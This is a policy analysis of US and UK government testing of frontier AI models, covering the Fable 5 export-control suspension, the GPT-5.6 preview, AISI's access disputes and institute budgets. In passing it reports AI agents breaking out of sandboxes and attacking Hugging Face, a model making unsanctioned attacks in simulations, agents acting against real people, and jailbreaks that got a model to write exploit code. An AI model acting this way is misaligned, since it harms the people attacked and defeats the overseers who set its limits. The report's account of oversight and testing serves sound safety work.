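Japan AISI, the Japanese counterpart of the British institute, argued in slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026 that AI behaviour takes shape in operation and is "not fully determined before deployment". Methods for monitoring models in use are not yet developed enough to address this. In a review published in March, based on three CAISI workshops and the research literature, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring after release.

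Developers can sometimes fix a problem after release that testing missed. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repair a fault or tighten a filter for every customer at the same time, but only after someone notices the problem.

### Models that nobody submits

Voluntary testing misses developers who don't take part, such as the makers of Chinese open models, and the American framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models from any country. The joint AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 could warn defenders, but it could not delay the model or get the copies already in circulation fixed.

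Supporters of vetting can answer that tests of closed models still give everyone advance notice, because open models trail closed ones by several months in cyber skills. OpenAI said in August that many outside models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had used against Hugging Face. This short lag makes the tests more useful as a warning to banks and hospitals, but it weakens the case for delaying one company's release, because the delay protects people only until a rival releases a similar model.

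The British government made a similar argument when members of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems or data centres. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office replied that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing such systems. This objection holds for a model on foreign servers or a criminal's own computer, but it does not justify leaving a British data centre running during an emergency.

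### Proposed remedies

Researchers and officials have proposed four main additions to pre-release testing. As of early December 2026, neither the US nor the UK required any of them for frontier models under national law.

| Remedy | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before internal use | The October guidance recommends risk assessments and outside auditors | No requirement; AISI gets models by agreement |
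| Repeat tests after release | CAISI's agreements allow them; no published schedule | AISI tests some released models; no published schedule |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary for control incidents, alongside existing cyber-incident duties | No duty specific to AI testing; a wider cyber bill was before Parliament in the autumn |
| Safety cases | Not required | Not required; AISI has researched them |

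Testing before internal use would address break-ins like these most directly. A reviewer would examine a powerful model before its developer connected it to company networks or ran thousands of copies with software tools. But testers have to run a model to find out whether it breaks out of a sandbox, so the review itself can cause a breakout. They would have to start with a few agents in a fully sealed system and add access gradually. OpenAI's own rules now require monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No government checks whether OpenAI follows these rules.

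Repeat testing is closest to existing practice, since the US and UK institutes already examine some released models. A fixed rule for retesting would need a trigger, such as a new tool or a large increase in computing time, because retesting after every small update would use up the testers' time.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses "incident report" to mean a formal notice to a designated public body. The American guidance asks developers to send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA after meeting any existing legal duties. Voluntary disclosure has been slow in some cases. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. MeriTalk's *NIST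 Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its main incident-response manual and may add a part on AI misuse and malfunctions.

The government can learn what happened from a report, but finding out why takes much more access. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder lists what investigators would need: the models themselves, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had some of this access when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist spent six days at OpenAI, where they read the agents' messages and studied about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. Neither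 AISI nor CAISI has the power to demand more access than this.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a claim, such as "releasing this model will not materially help novices make a biological weapon", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which step depends on a written test, which depends on the filters, and what change would make the argument fail. If the developer later adds a tool, it has to show that the argument still holds. Safety cases could cover internal use as well as release, and they require the company that knows the model best to explain why it is safe. But that company has the strongest reason to be persuaded by its own argument, and a well-organised case can still omit an important danger. Before July, for example, a case for OpenAI's sandbox would probably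 have treated each agent as working alone.

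## How test results affect release

AISI and CAISI have no power to stop a release, so a finding affects a release only if the developer acts on it or another part of the government steps in. The developer can fix the fault, as OpenAI did after CAISI's testers broke into ChatGPT Agent. It can also postpone the launch or limit the model to selected users. In April 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a few partners instead of the public, according to a June article in The Information. Officials can also force a change with legal powers that Congress created for other purposes.

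Sometimes a government test changes only the published information about a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and its system card has separate entries for cyber evaluations by CAISI and AISI.

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own. Nothing published suggests that an unfavourable government test prompted either step.

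### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before the release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

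On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

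Two weeks of negotiation followed. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once the company dealt with the government's security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

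The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Axios summarised the administration's position as being that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

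Anthropic considered the finding trivial. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models and that all of them produced the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so the order did not deny foreign attackers this ability. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to test. The company's first statement, on 12 June, had described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and did not mention the exploit code.

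Even if the comparison is right, the government had an argument for acting. According to Anthropic, the model behind Fable 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the safeguards keep the public from using that skill. A small weakness in the safeguards could be the first sign of a larger one. If officials had waited for proof of a larger weakness, an attacker might have exploited it first.

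Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the evaluators, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so cooperation on future models was part of the settlement.

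CAISI was involved in the later stages. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's judgement cannot explain the shutdown, because it thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted. That judgement may have helped to end the suspension. Lutnick's department houses both CAISI and the export-control bureau, so he could easily draw on the testers' work, but he has not said publicly how much weight he gave it.

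### The legal basis

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. They allow the Commerce Department to privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

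Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the authorities it cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by parties from certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits poorly with a ban that also covered British and Canadian customers. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

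A harder problem for the department is whether using an AI model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if someone releases the technology itself. Fable 5 users get answers to their requests but never see the model's parameters or source code. The department decided in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. If the same reasoning applies to Fable 5, the department had no authority over foreign customers in the United States. Access to the parameters probably is a release, so the rules could still cover Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with them.

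The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on huge numbers of a better model's answers, a method called distillation, so that access gradually gives away the technology. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But Harvard Law Review cites an existing rule under which the department does not treat a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work out the source code from it. That makes the department's case look weak, though not hopeless, since no rule addresses AI models directly.

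Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials". Commerce lifted the control a week later, probably too soon for a court to hear the arguments in full. Lutnick's successors could therefore use the same method without knowing whether it is lawful. A developer that received such a letter would have to decide quickly whether to risk the penalties.

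### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI's case began before the Fable 5 suspension ended. On 24 June the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, and he also discussed the model with Lutnick that day. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House's science and technology office had asked for the limit together with the Office of the National Cyber Director. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

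The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman's memo to staff described approval "customer by customer". Altman's version is more likely to be right, because he was explaining the arrangement to the people who had to carry it out, while the public post had to avoid embarrassing the White House.

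OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a general release and wanted a repeatable procedure for later models.

On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". CAISI had done further testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. OpenAI announced the launch late that night. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

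There is little evidence that the model changed during those 13 days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, states that the cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity, but that comparison is with earlier models, not the preview. It also reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks against the safeguards, but OpenAI had already given that figure on 26 June, so most of the work came before the preview. OpenAI did continue human red-teaming during the preview and may have made repairs that it did not describe.

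British testers had more visible results. Penligent, a security vendor, cites the system card as saying that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI fixed the specific attacks AISI reported. CAISI has not published its findings on GPT-5.6. On the available evidence, the US government restricted the release to finish testing, not because a test had gone badly.

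### Astra and later releases

It is unclear whether the government handled later models in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after officials completed the voluntary framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework seems to be intended for closed models this capable.

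AISI tested Astra before its release. It is not established whether American officials used their 30 days, asked for changes or approved the first customers. The same is true for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Outsiders can't infer much from the lack of an announcement, because the administration publishes so little about its reviews.

### Is the voluntary system a licence in practice?

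The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now decides which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. It says the export controls, the GPT-5.6 preview and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. After watching Anthropic lose its main product overnight, a developer will treat the administration's next request as an order.

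The Center says experts across the political spectrum agree. But Conner wrote both its article and the October Lawfare essay that uses the same phrase, so the two count as one opinion. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy and to giving this power to an administration he accuses of retaliating against its enemies.

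A White House official rejected the description on 8 July. The official told Axios that no permission is "required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the clause of order 14409 that disclaims licensing.

| | Order 14409 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer legally need permission? | No | Yes, for foreign users, after release | No |
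| Penalty for refusing | None in the order | Criminal and civil | None stated |
| Who chose the early users? | Developer and government jointly | For Mythos 5, the commerce secretary's list | OpenAI, with government approval according to Altman |
| How did the restriction end? | Not applicable | Letters from the commerce secretary | OpenAI launched after more tests and meetings |

The official's statement was true of the order but wrong about Fable 5. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed an actual licence and did not decide the scope of its release. The order's disclaimer did not limit the Commerce Department's export powers. In his letter of 26 June, quoted by Reddie (2026), Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. He took the term from the order, which uses it for members of a voluntary scheme.

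GPT-5.6 fits the Center's argument less well. OpenAI broke no law by planning an open launch, and nobody is known to have threatened it. According to Axios' source, the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But by the time the preview began, OpenAI had seen the government shut down a rival's models without giving detailed reasons. No large developer has yet released a model against the government's stated wishes, so the consequences of doing so are unknown.

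The government could put pressure on developers over release dates in several ways. Export controls are the most powerful, because they can take effect the same day and because a company that can't sort its users by nationality has to shut out all of them. They are most threatening when a developer needs stability, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only weeks earlier. Procurement decisions work more slowly. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk put its government business in doubt, and the Center notes that the government moved against Anthropic the day before OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems. A company that wants such contracts has a reason to go along with the government on release dates.

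Informal pressure, such as a call from the White House or a meeting with the commerce secretary, needs no legal authority and leaves little for a court to review. Testers also face it. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* that CAISI had been told to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the White House worked on the order.

"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes what happened to two companies in June and July. The evidence does not show that it describes a permanent system, because that depends on how officials have treated the models released since August. The argument would be much stronger if a developer declined a review and then received an export-control letter, and weaker if one declined and nothing happened.

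### What a fair procedure would need

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center likewise wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily. The disagreement is over how officials should use such a power, and the Fable 5 case shows where a procedure was missing.

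Published criteria would let a developer judge in advance which findings could stop a release. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools already offer?
- For how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
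- How easily could someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the third, since it mostly consists of asking the model to fix some code, which takes little skill. Officials could disagree with the company about the total and still use the same scale to discuss it. The companies writing the scale also sell the models being scored, so the government would need to set its own threshold for action.

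Deadlines matter because neither developer knew how long it would have to wait. Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice", and OpenAI could only promise a general release in the coming weeks. A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when it passes. If a restriction lapsed unless officials renewed it, a slow review would not by itself prolong the developer's wait.

Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the problem. Officials have good reason not to publish a working jailbreak while a model is on sale, but they could give the full evidence under secrecy rules to the developer, which has to fix the problem, and publish a short summary. Just Security suggested that Commerce explain the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. Lutnick's public explanation came at the end and was much vaguer. He wrote on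 X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). That could mean security against hackers, but it could also cover what the model tells people about politics, where opponents of vetting most fear government interference.

An appeal would have to go to someone other than the official who made the decision. Lutnick imposed the restriction, judged whether Anthropic had satisfied him and reserved the right to change his mind. The Center proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. An ordinary lawsuit would be too slow for a restriction that lasts 18 days, so an appeal would need a hearing within days. The restriction might stay in force until then in case the danger is real.

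It was also unclear whether the government treated developers equally. Forkast, a news site, pointed out that GPT-5.6 went on general release although AISI's jailbreaks of it were potentially more severe than the one that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market. The comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI reported and the two models' safeguards block different things. But the government has published no reasoning that would show whether it applied the same standard to both. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked the Commerce Department whether it would send similar letters to other developers. It also asked what criteria and timetable would govern Fable 5's return, and who in the administration would decide.

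In the government's defence, it had no procedure to follow in June. The order was ten days old when Lutnick acted, and the framework was seven weeks from completion. Just Security observed that without broader safety rules, one-off private letters may be the only tool the Commerce Department has. It was reasonable for officials to use that tool if they believed the danger was urgent. This defence is weaker for any restriction imposed after August.

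### Persuasion in Britain

AISI can only inform and persuade developers, and in its documented successes, they improved their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their protections against biological misuse after AISI's red-teaming in 2025, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that AISI's attacks had exploited in GPT-5.6. In these cases, the developers wanted to fix the flaws as much as the testers did, and could do so without giving up a launch.

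Other findings are harder to act on. When AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors, OpenAI reported no change in response. Fixing such a tendency might require months of retraining or a later release. No company delayed or cancelled a launch on AISI's advice in any of the documented British cases.

Under the British approach, AISI would have passed the Amazon report to Anthropic and recommended a fix, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while the two sides argued about how serious the flaw was. Customers would have kept a useful product, with no loss of safety if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things. But if the administration was right that the company had dismissed a real warning, the flaw would have remained for as long as Anthropic chose to leave it.

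## Britain's access to American models

AISI needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and nearly all the leading developers are American. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. The US government can therefore keep AISI from testing a model. It can order a developer to keep the model from foreigners, as Howard Lutnick did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It can also ask the developer to withhold the model, and the developer will probably agree because of the June order.

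As worded, Lutnick's order also covered AISI's British staff. On 16 June, while the order was in force, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister was describing the position a week earlier, and by 16 June AISI would have needed an American licence to keep using the models.

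### What the two governments share

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access, according to AISI. They ran their first joint tests that autumn. Since 2025, published cooperation on American models has mostly gone through the companies. For example, the two institutes evaluated GPT-5.5 separately. Their July 2026 joint assessment covered Kimi K3, an open-weight model, so neither government had to give the other access to an American product.

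### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, the company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch. When an opposition leader raised this in the Commons on 9 September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke about AI's risks and benefits for national security but did not address access, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

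Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, was more direct in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the US had the model. The letter confirms that AISI, like every other foreign organisation, lacked the model on the day it came out. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra. The published quotations don't show who decided on the restriction.

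AISI's being British doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of its pre-release testing. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet AISI was able to test it. Anthropic gave no public reason for treating Mythos 5.1 differently. The European Union's cybersecurity agency similarly began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

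### The reported White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's two anonymous sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That office had also reportedly helped persuade OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

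An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The story is credible because at least one official in each government supported it, though none did so by name. Both companies declined to comment.

The American official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. AISI had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. That fits the official's account only if American testers got each model first, and no public record shows whether they did.

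It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, because none of these accounts dates it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but the other accounts mention only Mythos 5.1.

### What ministers confirmed

The British government responded that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

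The British government rarely discusses its access to American models, so its silence is weak evidence either way. A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether AISI had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister and later AI minister in Burnham's cabinet, replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

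On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied for it (summarised in Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan said at Imperial College London the next day that ministers had been working with the US government and the developers for several weeks "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York.

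"Retain" implies that AISI never lost access, while the Telegraph's account implies that it did. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* presented the speech as the reversal of a White House ban that no minister had acknowledged. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Neither story says when access stopped or resumed, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI since 1 September.

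### What AISI has tested since

In the same speech, Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is an on-the-record statement by a named minister, but it doesn't show that the dispute was over, because Argon is a Google model and Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name all the other models being evaluated. Google had also said it would restrict Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, so AISI may have been testing it after those experts had access but before a wider release.

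Asked about access, he said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI's report of 1 December on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI is cooperating. OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter limits, which suggests that AISI had a version ordinary customers can't use. AISI could still have done all twelve runs after launch, since the report came out about two weeks after the model's release and the runs would take about eight days back to back at the median length of 15.4 hours.

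There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic's newest models. In mid-November AISI's blog listed no report on Mythos 5.1 or Argon, though AISI leaves many of its tests unpublished. Officials describe the access as voluntary but have not published its terms, including whether American testers must finish first, how long AISI then gets, and whether AISI can publish its findings without Washington's agreement.

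### Why Washington might want to go first

The American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners get the models. Order 14409 gives trusted partners early access for a similar reason. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, but their defenders have to wait for the models while American defenders get a head start.

Theft is another concern, since each additional organisation with access gives a thief another target. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. He was criticising the developers, and if AISI uses a model on the developer's own servers, the parameters stay there. But testers often use versions with safeguards switched off, and a stolen login to one could be dangerous even without the parameters. AISI's July incident,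 in which agents under test acted against real people, also gives American officials a specific reason to be cautious.

Another problem is that a British report could reveal a weakness that American officials found in classified tests of the same model, before the developer has fixed it. If the American officials test the model before AISI does, they can at least ask AISI to leave the weakness out of its report.

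The US government may want to control how far its technology spreads. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by TNW, argues that the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the same week as the Politico report.

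### What a US-first rule costs

AISI found problems in both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. CAISI may have found the same ones, but the public can't tell. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that CAISI had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that CAISI had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House oversees the American tests and decides when anyone else may start testing, nobody outside is well placed to catch a mistake before release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

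Testing also takes longer if the Americans go first. Suppose American officials use the full 30 days allowed by order 14409, and AISI then runs its light and standard tests, which together take two to four weeks. The total is 44 to 58 days, against about 30 if both teams work at once. Few developers will delay a launch for those extra weeks, so AISI would have to finish some of its work after release. Whenever the Americans couldn't share classified results, AISI would also repeat tests they had already run.

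The order offers a partial way round this. If the developer and the US government made AISI a trusted partner, AISI could test a model while banks and utilities had access but before its public release. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, long enough for AISI's light test but probably not for its full programme.

Allies also get less warning of the threats a model poses. AISI can't tell the National Cyber Security Centre what to prepare for if it hasn't had access to the model. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and Narayan said in October that a similar breach of Britain's defences was "likely, if not inevitable".

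### Britain's options

Britain has little to bargain with because developers find AISI's expert testing useful but can do without it. The British government increasingly needs the developers' models. Narayan said that two pilots using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities and other threats to public services. In December he described Britain as "beholden to companies elsewhere" because it had failed to build its own technology in the last wave, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*.

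A formal agreement with the US would deal most directly with the problem. It could name AISI as a trusted partner, limit the American head start and settle what AISI may publish. The US would get extra testing capacity in return. The two governments still sign technology agreements. Britain joined a US-led declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), though the reported terms don't mention model testing. A new agreement would also need firmer commitments than the 2024 one, which already promised shared access to models. If the US insisted on a veto over publication, Britain would lose much of the value of a second opinion.

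Making access a condition of sale would require legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in Britain's safeguards. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalls that early factory laws achieved little until Britain appointed inspectors in 1833. AISI, by contrast, has inspectors but no legislation giving them powers.

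Such a law would help if a company were reluctant to share a model, but much less if the US government opposed sharing it. If British law required a developer to share a model and the US government ordered it not to, the developer would probably stop selling the model in Britain. The law also couldn't have forced Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1, because the company wasn't offering that model to British customers.

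Ministers could achieve something similar without a new statute by refusing to buy models that AISI hasn't tested. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* already combines work on public services with research by AISI. But the policy would cover only what the government buys, and it would do the most harm when the best defensive tool came from a company that refused testing.

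**Other countries' institutes** can share methods and findings. AISI has agreements with Germany and Australia, and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* includes plans to exchange knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks. Poland's NASK institute has an agreement with OpenAI to explore ways of evaluating models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research*. An institute with access to a model may be able to warn one without it, if its terms of access allow. Together these countries could also make access a condition of sale in a much larger market than Britain's, but their published agreements with Britain don't include such a condition.

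**Testing only after release** needs no permission from the US government for products on general sale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want AISI to rely less on early access, suggest that it also do more research on verification and help set requirements for British companies that test AI. These changes would keep AISI useful if it lost access again. But AISI would find faults only after customers were exposed to them, and it would still need the developer's help to test a model without its safeguards. It might never be able to test a model like Mythos 5.1 if the developer kept the model within the United States.

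## Staff, money and outside testers

Britain has to ask for access to American models, but its testing institute has far more money and staff than the US government's. Neither institute is large relative to the number of new models, so both governments also have to decide how much testing to leave to outsiders.

### Budgets

AISI received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came from £2 billion for AI covering the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, Highways Magazine reported. Spread evenly, AISI's share is £60 million a year (about $80 million), slightly below the £66 million given in a Mint opinion column. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, which ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) lists among the Budget's measures.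 The Treasury didn't say how many years the extra money covers. If it covers the same four, the average rises to £90 million a year.

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing base slightly higher, at $11 million. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. Transformer spreads the loan over two years and puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million. AISI's £60 million is therefore between five and eight times CAISI's budget, depending on whether the loan is counted.

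The Trump administration has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 financial year, which began in October. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $28 million. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The same request would cut the total budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $1.85 billion to $854 million, mostly by ending one-off projects that Congress had chosen. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year and a basis in law, told a hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need about $100 million. In November the Associated Press still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million.

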